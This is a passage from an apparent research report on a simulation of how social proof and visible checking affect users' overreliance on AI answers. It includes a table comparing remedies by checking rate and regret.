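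Contact between users did not by itself increase overreliance. With social proof switched off, users who learned from one another's experience developed more similar levels of trust in the AI, but overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31.

The next table compares remedies when s is 0.3. Regret is the value that users lose compared with always making the best choice.

| Condition | Rate of checking | Regret |
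|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking costs less | 12% | 0.24 |
| Social proof is weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
| Users also see others checking | 100% | 0.07 |

Making checking visible looks far better than making it easier, but this depends partly on the simulation's settings. Visible checking had a strength of 1.0, more than three times the 0.3 for visible unchecked use. With weaker settings, checking recovered only partly. An experiment with real teams could vary whether people see their colleagues check AI answers and measure whether they then check more themselves.

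The simulation keeps the AI's quality constant, so it does not cover new conditions, but its assumptions suggest why a group might be slow to notice them. At a checking rate of 0.2%, all 400 users would check fewer than one answer per step between them, and the signals from their unchecked answers would be too optimistic.
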